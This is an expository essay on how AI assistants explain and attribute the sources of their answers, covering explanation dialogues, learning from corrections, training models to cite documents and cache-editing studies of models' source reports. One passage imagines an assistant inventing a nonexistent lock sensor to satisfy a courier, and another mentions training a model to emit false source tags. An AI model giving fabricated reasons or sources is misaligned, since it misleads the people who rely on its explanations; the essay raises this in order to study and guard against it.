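for "agent *i* uses *t* to justify *F*", where *t* is a piece of evidence or a proof. An explanation is a tree. Its leaves are hypotheses, and each step derives a new statement from those before it. A listener understands the explanation if and only if they can already justify every hypothesis and every step.

Suppose the assistant explains to a tenant that the north door is locked after six (*A*) and that it is after six (*B*), so the door is locked now (*C*). The tenant has looked at a clock, which gives them a reason *b* for *B*. They can also follow the step from *A* and *B* to *C*, and *d* stands for their justification of that step. If they have a reason *a* for the rule too, they can combine the three into a justification of *C*:

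*d* · *a* · *b*

If the tenant has never heard of the rule, the justification has a gap, which the logic marks with a variable:

*d* · *x*_A · *b*

The explanation has then failed, although every statement in it is true. It has failed in a useful way, because the variable shows what is missing. Suppose the tenant received the same message from Ana as the assistant did but never connected it with tonight. They have a reason *m* to believe that Ana sent it and a reason *k* to believe that she is right about the doors, and they accept the step *e* from these two facts to the rule. If the assistant now explains that the rule comes from Ana, the tenant can fill the gap:

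*d* · (*e* · *m* · *k*) · *b*

The variable is gone, so the tenant now understands why the door is locked. They already knew each piece of the explanation, and the assistant connected them. The second explanation would fail at *k* for a visitor who has never heard of Ana. If the visitor can see the light on the lock and knows what it means, the assistant might do better to point out that the light is red.

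The explainer usually doesn't know in advance what the listener can justify, so in Luo and colleagues' model the listener marks each statement 1 if they can justify it and 0 if they can't. If they mark *A* and *B* with 1 but *C* with 0, the problem is the step from *A* and *B* to *C*. If they mark both *A* and *C* with 0, the explainer learns that they can't justify *A* but can't yet tell whether they would accept the step. After each round, the explainer updates its picture of the listener and chooses between explaining the part they couldn't justify and finding a different explanation of the original claim. It considers only explanations that it can justify itself and that contain nothing it knows the listener can't justify. Among these, it prefers the one with the fewest parts that the listener might not be able to justify, and it breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps.

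Luo and colleagues prove that such a conversation ends with the listener justified in believing the claim, provided that the explainer knows at least one explanation the listener can understand. The proof assumes that there are finitely many explanations and that the listener's feedback is truthful. The second assumption is strong, because people may say "I see" just to be polite. The model is also stricter than Austin was about trusting other people's word, because its listeners never accept a hypothesis just because the explainer has stated it, though a courier in a hurry normally would. This strictness suits a partner who is asking because they don't yet trust the assistant.

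### How explanations help a teacher correct a learner

If the partner knows more than the learner, a good explanation shows the partner what the learner has got wrong. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2025) describes a system that learns to recognise types of toy truck in this way. At first, the system knows that trucks have cabins and carry loads, but it isn't very good at recognising either. It doesn't know what types of truck exist or which parts distinguish them.

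In one exchange, the teacher shows the learner a truck and asks what kind it is. The learner says it is a dump truck. The teacher replies that it is a missile truck and asks, "Why did you think this is a dump truck?" The learner points to part of the image and says it thought this was a dumper, the tipping container on the back of a dump truck. The teacher says it isn't, so the learner stores that part of the image as an example of something that is not a dumper. From the first correction, it also stores the whole truck as an example of a missile truck and a counterexample of a dump truck. These examples change how it classifies the next image, without a long round of retraining.

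The teacher's reply depends on whether the learner misidentified a part, relied on a part that doesn't distinguish the two types of truck, or had no rule. In the harder version of the task, both dump trucks and container trucks have dumpers. If the learner calls a container truck a dump truck and gives its dumper as the reason, the teacher agrees that the part is a dumper, adds that container trucks have them too, and explains that the two types have different cabins. If the learner can't give a reason, the teacher tells it which parts distinguish the two types.

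The learner finds its reason in the same calculation that produced its answer. Its vision software estimates the probability that each object is a certain type of truck or a certain part, and a reasoning program combines these estimates with the rules it has learned. When the teacher asks why, the learner searches this calculation for observations that were sufficient for the answer. It leaves out the observation that the whole object looked like a dump truck, because the teacher couldn't do much with that. In this small way the learner chooses an explanation to suit its partner, but the teacher won't hear that the truck's overall look may have contributed to the answer.

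Park and colleagues compared three versions of the learner. The first used vision alone and received only the correct name of each truck. The second also learned the teacher's rules but always said it couldn't explain its mistakes. The third gave explanations and received corrections to them. Each version had 120 training conversations. The researchers counted the mistakes and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They also varied how well the learner could recognise parts at the start.

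| Task | Part recognition at the start | Comparison of total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Four types, different loads | Poor | Fewest with explanations, then with rules, then with vision alone (*p* < 0.000001 for each difference) |
| Five types, some sharing a load or cabin | Poor | Fewer with explanations than with rules alone (*p* = 0.015) |
| Five types | Medium | Fewer with explanations than with rules alone (*p* = 0.005) |
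| Five types | Good | Slightly fewer with explanations than with rules alone, but possibly by chance (*p* = 0.187) |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good. On the harder task with poor part recognition, the learner that had rules but gave no explanations did worse than the one with vision alone. The two kinds of cabin look alike, and a rule about cabins probably does more harm than good if the learner can't tell them apart. Explanations showed the teacher which part the learner had misidentified, and they brought the learner back to slightly better than vision alone. With good part recognition, the teacher had less to correct.

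The teacher in these experiments followed a fixed plan, and Park and colleagues assumed that its rules were always correct. Human teachers are less patient and make mistakes. The results are still good evidence that a partner's follow-up to an explanation can carry more information than the right answer alone. An earlier method by Teso and Kersting also learns from explanations, by turning them into counterexamples for training.

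In the first exchange, the learner's explanation was wrong about the truck, since the part wasn't a dumper, but it was useful because the learner really had taken the part for one. If the learner had named a more plausible part that it hadn't relied on, the teacher would have corrected a belief that played no role in the mistake. Similarly, if the building assistant tells Ana on the night of a concert that it thinks the door is locked because it is after six, she can reply that the rule doesn't apply on event nights, but only because the assistant has cited the rule it used.

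### How much a correction should change

A partner who disputes an explanation may be wrong, so the assistant shouldn't accept every correction. A visitor who says the north door now stays open until eight may have read a new sign or may be thinking of another building. Rago and Martinez, in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply the AGM theory of belief change to this problem. They consider a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and represent what people know about it as two sets of rules. One set records the classifier's output in particular known cases, and the other contains general rules that explain its behaviour. A user gives feedback as a new rule, which may conflict with either set.

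They distinguish three situations by how far the system should trust the feedback:

| Situation | Who gives feedback | What should win in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A single user, such as a developer fixing errors | The feedback |
| Evaluation | A small group of users, such as experts | Neither automatically; the system may change both |
| Deployment | Many users | The existing knowledge |

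Belief change theorists state requirements like these as postulates, conditions that any acceptable method of revision must meet. The success postulate requires the system to accept every new piece of information. Rago and Martinez find it suitable for development but too strong for a deployed system, where weaker versions would let the system accept part of the feedback or none. Another postulate, relevance, allows the system to give up an old rule only if the rule contributes to a conflict with the feedback. Rago and Martinez consider relevance desirable in all three situations.

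In the north door example, the development rule would fit Ana's corrections while she sets up the assistant, and the deployment rule would fit remarks from passing visitors. The assistant might accept part of a visitor's correction, for example by recording that the door was open at seven on one evening while keeping the general rule. Rago and Martinez warn that partial acceptance could introduce bias if the system applied a correction to only some of the people it was meant to cover, such as one ethnic minority.

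Their proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiment. It also has a consequence that matters for explanations in general. The revision changes the rules that describe the classifier, not the classifier itself, so the two can drift apart. To measure the drift, Rago and Martinez use a property they call coherence. A rule is τ-coherent with the model if

(known cases covered by the rule in which the model's output agrees with it) / (all known cases covered by the rule) ≥ τ

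where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose visitors' feedback has changed a rule to "the north door is open until eight", but the underlying model still answered "locked" in nine of the ten recorded cases between six and eight. The share is then only 0.1. A visitor who asked for an explanation would hear their own correction repeated back and might be pleased with it, but the explanation would not describe how the model answers. Rago and Martinez suggest that a large drift could be a signal to retrain the model. Until someone does so, the system should present such a rule as what users have told it, not as the reason for its answers.

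### Does being able to ask help?

The case for this view depends partly on whether people understand more when they can ask questions. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* that most studies of explanatory chatbots have asked people for their opinion of the system instead of testing what they understood. They worry that designers may therefore be making these systems more likeable but no more informative. Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results. In some, people understood more but took longer and were less satisfied, and adaptive explanations didn't always beat fixed ones.

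They ran an experiment with 200 people who had no special expertise. A model predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year from attributes such as age, occupation and investments. The experiment had three phases:

1. The participants classified some cases using only their own intuition.
2. They studied other cases. For each one, they first made a guess, then saw the model's prediction and explanations of it. To check what they had learned, they then predicted the model's output for a modified version of the case.
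3. They returned to the cases from the first phase and predicted what the model would say, without any help.

One group of participants read a written report that gave all the explanations at once. The other group chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. They could ask, for instance, which attributes had affected the prediction most, or what would have to be different for the prediction to change. The participants who chose their own questions understood the model significantly better (*p* < 0.004), as measured by how well they could predict its output.

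This is better evidence for the view than user satisfaction, because participants could not score well just by feeling that they had understood. It doesn't show exactly what helped. Participants may have learned more because they could pursue their own questions, or because one short answer at a time is easier to take in than a full report. The chatbot couldn't interpret free text or adapt its wording to the person, so the experiment tested the choice of questions rather than a real conversation. The participants were also learning how a model makes predictions, not where it had learned a particular fact. Someone asking about the north door might benefit less, since a complete account of that belief may fit into two sentences.

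### When a satisfied partner is misinformed

The obvious objection is that a partner can be satisfied with a false answer. Suppose the assistant tells the courier that the lock's sensor shows the door is bolted, when there is no sensor. The courier believes it, has no more questions and walks round to the south entrance. The answer succeeds by the courier's own standard, and it may be more convincing than "Ana said so in March". A system trained to satisfy partners could learn to give such answers, because an invented reason can be made to fit whatever the partner already believes.

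Being able to ask follow-up questions gives some protection. If the courier asked when the sensor last reported and the assistant had to look up the reading, the lookup would show that the story was false. But a language model can also invent a time, and the courier is unlikely to ask, because a satisfying answer leaves little reason to.

Luo and colleagues' model excludes this case through two conditions, only one of which engineers could copy. The explainer may use only statements that it can itself justify, which would prevent the assistant from inventing a sensor. The model also assumes that everything an agent believes is true, which no engineer can guarantee. If Ana's rule lapsed with this month's change of hours, the assistant could sincerely give an explanation that connected with everything the tenant believed, and leave the tenant with a well-supported false belief.

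The view therefore needs a constraint that doesn't depend on the partner's reaction. The partner's question can determine which facts the assistant mentions and how it words them, but not what the facts are. If the assistant says that it learned something from Ana, this has to match its provenance record. If it says that her message produced its answer, someone should have tested that by removing the message, or the assistant should present the claim as a guess. With this constraint, the fourth view can't replace the other three, because the assistant needs their records and measurements to have reliable facts to choose from.

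A selection of true statements can mislead, so checking each one separately isn't enough. "Ana, the caretaker, told me" is accurate and would satisfy most couriers, but it omits the date of her message and the change of hours, the two facts most likely to make them doubt the answer. The assistant should therefore volunteer any information it has that would probably change how much this partner relies on the belief. Here it might say, "Ana told me in March that the north door is locked after six. The opening hours changed this month, and I don't know whether that affects this door." This takes a few seconds longer to read and leaves the courier less certain, but it lets them decide to try the north door first if it is closer.

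## Whether a language model can cite its training documents

Measuring which training texts influenced an answer takes a lot of computation, and someone outside the model has to do it. It would be easier if the model itself could name the source. Suppose the building's owners train the assistant's language model on the handbook, the notices and Ana's old messages instead of keeping them in a store. When a partner asks about the north door, could the model give the right answer and name the document the answer came from?

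One view is that a model's weights don't record where its knowledge came from, so only an outside search can supply a source. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that the explicit link to training data disappears once the data has been compressed into the weights, and the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that current models were not designed with a focus on linking source data to outputs. The other view is that this loss results from how engineers train models, and that they could train a model to keep the link. Both works leave room for this, and Mo and colleagues built a system that tries it.

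*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) explains why ordinary training keeps no link between what a model learns and the document it came from. Engineers usually remove information about a text's source before training a model on it. Training only reduces the model's error in predicting the next token, so remembering a page's address doesn't help if the address isn't in the text. Scientific papers contain citations, but these give the sources of claims taken from other works and don't identify the paper in which they appear.

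Language models asked for references have often invented convincing ones. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found fabrication rates of 86 per cent and up to 91 per cent. They also found that 24 to 46 per cent of the few real references were misattributed. A chatbot with web search can look up a real document, but the citation then comes from the search, not from training.

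### Labelling the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested whether a model could learn to cite its training documents. They continued training TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion weights, on documents that each carried a unique identifier. They then instruction-tuned it, which means they trained it on sample questions with the desired replies. Each reply contained an answer and the identifier of the document that supported it.

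BioCite is a corpus of 100,000 short documents about fictitious people, invented so that researchers could be certain which document contained each fact. Each document combines facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in only one document. One document says that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, Marleigh Austin works at SpaceX, Isaiah Brown studied graphic design and Kyle Goodwin works at Campari Group, among other facts. Its identifier is "bro-goo-aus-joh", the first three letters of the four surnames in random order. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give that identifier.

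All the documents went into the continued training, but only half went into the instruction tuning. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on the other half, so it had to cite documents that it had read but had never practised citing. Its success depended heavily on where they had put the identifier:

| Place of the identifier | Citations of documents from the other half |
|---|---|
| Once, at the beginning | Poor, and the answers were worse too |
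| Once, at the end | Poor |
| After every sentence | Right document ranked first for 47.3% of correct answers |
| Once, at the end, with the model reciting the document before citing it | Reasonable |

When the identifier came at the end of the document, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question contains only one fact. Putting the identifier after every sentence trains the model to produce it after individual facts. Another solution is recitation, in which the model answers "Microsoft Teams", writes out the rest of the document from memory, and then predicts the identifier, much as it did in training. This makes every answer longer.

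Khalifa and colleagues also had to prevent the model from drawing on one document while it processed another. Engineers usually pack several short documents into one training sequence to use their hardware efficiently. The model can then use one document's text when it predicts the identifier of the next, and associates the wrong facts with that identifier. In early experiments, this severely damaged the citations.

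The figure of 47.3 per cent covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 88.8 per cent of the total, so the model gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42 per cent of questions. That is far better than chance with 100,000 documents. The surname in the question reveals part of the identifier, but there were only 557 surnames, so each one probably appears in about 500 documents. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, to which the question contained no clue, the model still ranked the right document first for 39.8 per cent of its correct answers.

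The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. This data augmentation tripled the training text from 5.7 to 17.1 million tokens. Copying the facts into other documents instead helped the model answer more questions correctly but didn't improve its citations.

To check whether the training had damaged the model's general command of language, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text:

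perplexity = exp(average of −log *p* over the tokens)

The −log *p* here is the same measure of error that training reduces. A model that always chose between 20 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 20, so lower is better. Perplexity rose even without identifiers, because BioCite doesn't resemble ordinary text. It rose most with an identifier after every sentence, which also increased the number of training tokens by about 80 per cent. A single identifier at the end, combined with recitation, gave the best balance between citations and general quality.

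### Real documents

Huang and colleagues tried the idea on about 392 million tokens of more realistic text. Their corpus consists of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a collection of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. They used titles as identifiers because models remember titles better. In a preliminary test, a small model that was shown a paper picked the right title 53.3 per cent of the time, but the right structured numeric identifier only 2 per cent of the time.

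They compared two ways of teaching the link. In *passive indexing*, they simply added the title after each stretch of a document. In *active indexing*, they also had language models write practice material in both directions:

- From source to fact: questions that name a document and ask about something in it, with answers.
- From fact to source: questions that require information from several related documents, with answers that cite a title for each claim.

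The practice material was about seven times as long as the original corpus. The table shows citation precision, the percentage of the model's citations that were correct, for passive and then active indexing. For the papers and invented documents, a correct citation had to name the one document the question was based on. For Wikipedia and web pages, another model judged whether the cited document supported the claim.

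| Model | Wikipedia | Web pages | Papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion weights | 17.1 → 23.9 | 7.1 → 19.7 | 1.1 → 20.0 | 1.8 → 10.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 24.1 → 30.9 | 8.9 → 29.3 | 2.4 → 32.6 | 2.4 → 24.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 27.1 → 40.9 | 9.3 → 33.2 | 2.3 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 30.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 27.8 → 31.7 | 9.3 → 30.7 | 3.6 → 39.3 | 1.9 → 36.2 |

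Larger models cited better within each family, but they did well outside Wikipedia only after active indexing. Adding more practice material also helped, and citations were still improving when the material reached 16 times the length of the original text. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training from fact to source gave a precision of 21.6 per cent on the invented documents, training from source to fact gave 12.6 per cent, and using both gave 24.4 per cent.

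Huang and colleagues tried putting the title after each fact, which had worked best on BioCite, but the 7-billion-parameter model's precision was only 2.5 per cent on both papers and invented documents. BioCite states each fact in one simple sentence, but in a real document a fact may be spread over a page, and the question may be worded quite differently.

Further tests on the invented documents showed that a model can remember a document's title and still fail to cite it. After extra repetitions of passive indexing, a model named the right title for 74.6 per cent of documents when given the full text, but only 6 per cent of the time when given just the question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2 and 54.2 per cent.

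The model might have been guessing a plausible title. To check this, the researchers ranked all 6,822 titles by how closely their meaning matched each question and answer. The right title came 208th on average. Even in the group where the title gave the least help, 40 per cent of the citations were correct, so the model had learned to do more than match titles. But it sometimes cited a plausible title instead of the right one. When asked for the date of the last game in Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, one model gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the invented document about local sports that contained it.

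For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received three examples of how to cite but no training on the corpus. Its precision was 23 per cent on Wikipedia and zero on papers and web pages. The zero on web pages means little, because a language model made up some of their titles for this experiment, and GPT-4.1 couldn't have known those.

### Combining memory with search

A model that can cite from memory may still do better with a search engine. In a test by Huang and colleagues on the invented documents, the model answered 31.9 per cent of questions correctly from memory alone, while a standard search-based system with a good search engine answered 62.2 per cent. A system that also used the trained model when the search results seemed insufficient did only slightly better, at 62.5 per cent.

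Memory helped much more when most of the results came from a weaker search engine. The standard system then fell to 19.8 per cent, while a model trained to use both its memory and the search results reached 36.1 per cent. These figures are for the answers, but Huang and colleagues report that combining memory and search was generally best for citations as well. The benefit of training a model to cite from memory therefore depends on how well search works. An owner who can keep the building's documents in a reliable, searchable store would gain little from also training the model to cite them.

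### Labels for whole datasets

These experiments are small by current standards. Huang and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion weights, and they point out that commercial developers train on trillions of tokens. No developer appears to have published a comparable test of whether a leading commercial model can cite its training documents.

Some researchers label training data by provider or dataset rather than by document. In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (2023), the model learns to insert invisible marks into its text, which software decodes to identify the data provider. DebugLM, by Mo and colleagues, gives each training dataset a tag, which the model adds to its answer when a developer puts a special marker before the question. A developer who finds a harmful answer can then see which dataset to examine. Mo and colleagues tested DebugLM on two models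 with 8 billion weights and five datasets, including one about medicine and one about fictitious authors. On average, the tags were right for 95.9 per cent of test questions with one model and 95.7 per cent with the other.

A separate classifier with only 1 billion weights did slightly better, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent, even though it had no access to the larger models' weights and had only learned what each dataset looked like. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the tags reveal anything about how the model reached its answer.

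In another test, Mo and colleagues asked questions that required facts from two sources with different tags, and had the model answer each question ten times. They counted the tracing as successful if both correct tags appeared somewhere in the ten answers, and didn't penalise extra tags. The two models passed more than 99 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of one model's answers were correct, and 21 per cent of the other's. In most cases, then, the models gave the tags of the sources they should have used but got the answer wrong.

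### Does a correct citation identify the cause?

A training document, like a stored message, can support an answer without having influenced it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls an attribution *corroborative* if the source supports the answer and *contributive* if the source is a training source that influenced the answer.

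Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. measured whether the cited document supported the answer or was the one designated as its source. Neither group removed a document from the training data to see whether the answer changed. This hardly matters in BioCite, where the people are fictitious and each fact appears in only one document, so a correct identifier names the document from which the model learned the fact. But the researchers ensured that each fact had only one source, and a partner can't tell from a citation alone whether that is the case.

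Huang and colleagues make a stronger claim for active indexing. They argue that because the model learns each fact together with its document's title, reproducing the title is evidence both that the document supports the fact and that the model learned the fact from that document. I don't think this follows.

One is that the model can attach a source to an answer that it didn't produce. When Huang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to a question, the model named the right title 66.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for its own answers. Khalifa and colleagues' training works in a similar way, since it maximises

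log P(answer | question) + log P(identifier | question, answer)

The second term rewards the model for predicting the identifier from the words of the question and answer. It does not require the model to use whatever produced the answer. The same stored knowledge may well produce both, but we would also expect a correct identifier if the model had learned a separate association between certain statements and certain titles.

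The citation also depends entirely on the labels. If the owners accidentally swapped the labels on Ana's message and the lift notice before training, the model would learn to cite the lift notice for the north door, even though it had learned the rule from the same words. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags that make invented information look trustworthy.

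The model may also have known the fact before it learned the document's label. Huang and colleagues started with models that had already learned much of Wikipedia. Even without continued training on the labelled corpus, 20 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations on the Wikipedia questions were correct. When such a model cites an article correctly after the continued training, the article may support a belief that the model had already acquired from another page.

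Finally, most of the extra training text in active indexing comes from language models that were asked to restate the documents, so the model may have learned a fact from a restatement rather than from the document itself. The restatement can also introduce mistakes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their published examples, an answer says the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* aired in the 1950s and names the article on the film director Jack Arnold as its source. The series began in 1971. A model that learned this mistake could cite the article for it, even if the article never said so.

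### When many documents state the same fact

Khalifa and colleagues leave facts that appear in several documents to future work, though most widely known facts do. The training objective gives some idea of what would happen. A model minimises its average error when the probability it gives to each identifier equals that identifier's share of the training examples. Suppose the rule about the north door occurs once in Ana's message and nine times in the handbook, always followed by the document's identifier. A model that learned these examples perfectly would give

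P(handbook | rule) = 0.9 and P(Ana's message | rule) = 0.1

The model would normally cite the handbook, because that is the more frequent label. The citation would be true in the sense that the handbook contains the rule, but the handbook's author might have copied it from Ana, and the model might have given the same answer without the handbook.

If ten documents each stated the rule once, each would have a probability of 0.1, and small random differences in training would determine which one the model cited.

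Repetition also makes citations hard to grade. Huang and colleagues found that in 7 per cent of their examples from the invented documents, the model cited a document that supported its answer but wasn't the designated source. Readers can use these citations to check the answer, but only an experiment could show whether the model learned the fact from the cited document.

Mo and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether their tags would work with millions of overlapping sources. Gu and colleagues, who searched the training data of the small nanochat models, say that finding where in that data a model learned a fact is an open research question.

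### Is it enough for the source to support the answer?

Shaier and colleagues argue that language models should cite their training data. In their view, readers can never fully trust a model in areas such as medicine unless they can check its output. Citations would make checking quicker, help readers learn more and give authors credit. Shaier and colleagues would require a citation for any claim that is presented as objectively true and whose source isn't obvious from the input. An answer to a medical question that draws on training data would need one, but a translation wouldn't, because its content comes from the user's text.

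They require that the cited document support the answer and that a person can check it, but explicitly do not require that the document caused the answer. This standard is reasonable for a partner who wants to know whether the north door is locked, but not for a technician who needs to know which document to remove.

If support is enough, though, the source doesn't have to come from the model's memory, and an outside search may work better, although search has its own difficulties. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tried to find the article behind each answer. Some questions were plain, and others were indirect, disguised or surrounded by irrelevant text. The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source among its first ten results only 37.3 per cent of the time on average, and a ranking program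 trained for the task raised this to 52.2 per cent.

The researchers made the search harder by adding near-copies of the articles, which kept the subject and much of the wording but deleted or changed the facts needed for the answer. It would be useful to test learned citations the same way. If a model cited an altered copy as readily as the original, its citations would be based on the topic rather than on the source of the fact.

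Shaier and colleagues also warn that people tend to trust a statement more when it has a citation, and that many won't open the source to check. The methods of Khalifa and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues could make this worse, because they allow the model to output only identifiers that exist in the training data. This prevents invented references, but every wrong citation then points to a real document. A partner who looks up an invented title will find nothing and become suspicious, but if the assistant cites the wrong page of a real handbook, the partner has to read the page to discover the mistake.

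## Whether a model's reports about its sources reflect how it answered

A partner who asks the building assistant why it thinks the north door is locked may get a source report, such as "That was in Ana's message" or "I already knew that," instead of a citation. The model generates this report one token at a time, like all its output. The report may draw on something inside the model that reflects how the answer came about, or it may just be the most likely thing to say next. The words alone don't show which. If Ana's message is in the context and states the rule, anyone reading the conversation would guess that the answer came from it, and would often be right without knowing anything about what went on inside the model.

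### How people judge where a memory came from

People have a similar problem with their own memories. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. In an influential 1993 account, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay argued that a memory has no label naming its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports that memories of things people perceived tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more of the thinking that produced them. A tenant who remembers the sound of Ana's voice will conclude that she told him about the door. This inference can be wrong. In experiments with pairs of words, people often mistake a word they imagined for one they saw.

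In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described a related failure, in which people misreport what caused their own judgements. They argued that people often explain a judgement using general ideas about what would cause it, which an onlooker could supply just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this work as a warning for research on language models, along with Koriat's finding that people's apparent insight into what they have memorised can come from mere familiarity. A language model could similarly misjudge which words in a conversation were its own, or give a sensible but false account of why it answered as it did.

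### Changing the model's state before asking about the source

Afendulev and colleagues investigated how a model produces a source report. In their experiment, a model reads a one-sentence document and answers a factual question. It then says whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from what it already knew ("knowledge"). They considered three ways it might decide:

1. It looks at the document again and checks whether the answer is there.
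2. It compares the answer with what it learned in training. If it said that the capital of France is Tokyo but knows that it is Paris, the answer probably came from the document.
3. It uses a trace that the earlier computation left behind.

The experiment relies on a language model's key-value cache. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers at each layer of the network, a key and a value. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to determine how much attention to pay to each earlier token, and it draws information from the values. The cache stores these lists so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The numbers cached for a question depend on which document came before it, so researchers can change the cached state of a question and answer without changing their wording.

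Afendulev and colleagues started with 155 facts of eight kinds, including capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. They wrote seven documents for each fact, all the same length in tokens, so that they could copy cached state from one run into the same positions in another. They tested four models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with between 7 and 32 billion weights. The main experiments told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew. For the question about the capital of France, the expected results were:

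| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. The results were the same for all four models:

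| Edit | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document that the model had followed | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the answer | 0% |
| Copy in the question-and-answer state from a run with a different kind of document | 100% |
| Copy in that state from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

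The first three rows are evidence against the idea that the model rereads the document to determine the source of its answer. After a replacement, the models could quote the new document word for word, so they had access to it, but their source reports didn't change. The fourth row is evidence against the idea that the model just compares the answer with its knowledge. In those transplants, both runs gave the same answer, such as "Paris", and the recipient kept its own document. The transplant changed only the hidden state of the question and answer, and the source report changed as a result.

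The pattern was almost as strong with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Between 98.4 and 100 per cent of "context" reports stayed the same when a false paragraph was removed or replaced, and 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports followed a transplant. The question's state and the answer's state both seem to matter. With the short documents, copying only the question's state changed at least 75 per cent of reports in three of the models, but only 30 per cent in one test of the fourth. Copying only the answer's state usually changed very few reports.

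### Steering the report

A transplant replaces a large amount of information at once. To find the part that affects the report, Afendulev and colleagues compared the cached values from runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. At each layer they took the average difference, *d*, and added it to or subtracted it from the values in new runs:

new value = old value ± α × *d*

In the two smaller models, the researchers calculated the differences from some kinds of facts and tested them on others, so the edit couldn't depend on particular facts. At α = 1, when the edit was as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run, it changed between 0 and 43 per cent of reports, depending on the model and the document. At α = 3, it changed at least 98.9 per cent of reports in every condition. Random edits of the same size changed at most 1.1 per cent.

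An edit three times the normal size might put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. Another experiment avoided this problem by using numbers from real runs. The researchers again copied the state of one run into another, but kept the recipient's own numbers along the directions they had found, for keys as well as values. The transplant then changed only 1.1 per cent of reports in one model and none in the other. When they copied only the numbers along those directions, 97.9 per cent of reports changed in the first model and 100 per cent in the second. These directions therefore account for nearly all of the transplant's effect on the report.

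These values also seem to affect how the model chooses its answer. Changing them while the model read the question and answered often made it switch sources. The two models switched sources in 71 and 51 per cent of answers when they were told to follow the document but steered towards memory, and in 85 and 73 per cent when they were told to distrust the document but steered towards it. Random edits switched at most 4 per cent of answers, except in one model told to distrust the document, where they switched 24 per cent.

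### Was the document used, or only available?

These results are good evidence that the source reports in this experiment depend on a trace of the earlier computation. However, a report that depends on this trace can still be inaccurate. For example, one model read about snow and answered "Paris" from memory. When it received a transplanted state from another run, it reported that its answer had come from the document. The report matched that state but was wrong about the model's own run.

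Without any edits, the trace presumably comes from the right run, but it isn't clear whether it records that the document affected the answer or only that the document was relevant and contained the answer. When the document says that the capital of France is Tokyo and the model answers "Tokyo", both are true. When the document says "Paris", only the second is true, because the model would have answered "Paris" anyway. The experiment's expected report in that case was "context", which a model might give simply because it had seen a relevant document. The building assistant might likewise credit Ana's message just because the message was there.

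Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate whether a model used a document from whether the document was merely available. They kept a false document fixed and changed the instructions, so that the model followed the document in one run and its memory in the other. Using the difference between these runs to steer the model's reports worked unevenly. In one model, it turned nearly all "context" reports about false documents into "knowledge" but hardly ever did the reverse. The model's answers also differed between the two runs, so the difference may partly reflect the words of the answers. The researchers conclude that the question is still open.

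The researchers also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report before any edit. For most models and conditions, 92 to 100 per cent of runs passed, which suggests that the models usually reported the obvious source in these simple cases. But the 0 and 100 per cent in the results apply only to the runs that passed. The researchers used only one wording of the source question, with two possible answers, so nobody knows whether a model would report the same source if a partner worded the question differently.

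The partner may also ask later. In the experiment, the question-and-answer state stayed in the cache even when the document was gone. But if the building assistant's software rebuilt the conversation the next day without Ana's message, it would compute a new state from the remaining words. The old trace would be lost, and the assistant would have to base its source report on something else.

### Telling supplied words from its own

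A source report can also be wrong about who said something. If the assistant guesses that the side doors close at six and later treats the guess as something Ana said, the partner will trust it as much as Ana's word. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan and colleagues tested this ability in six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

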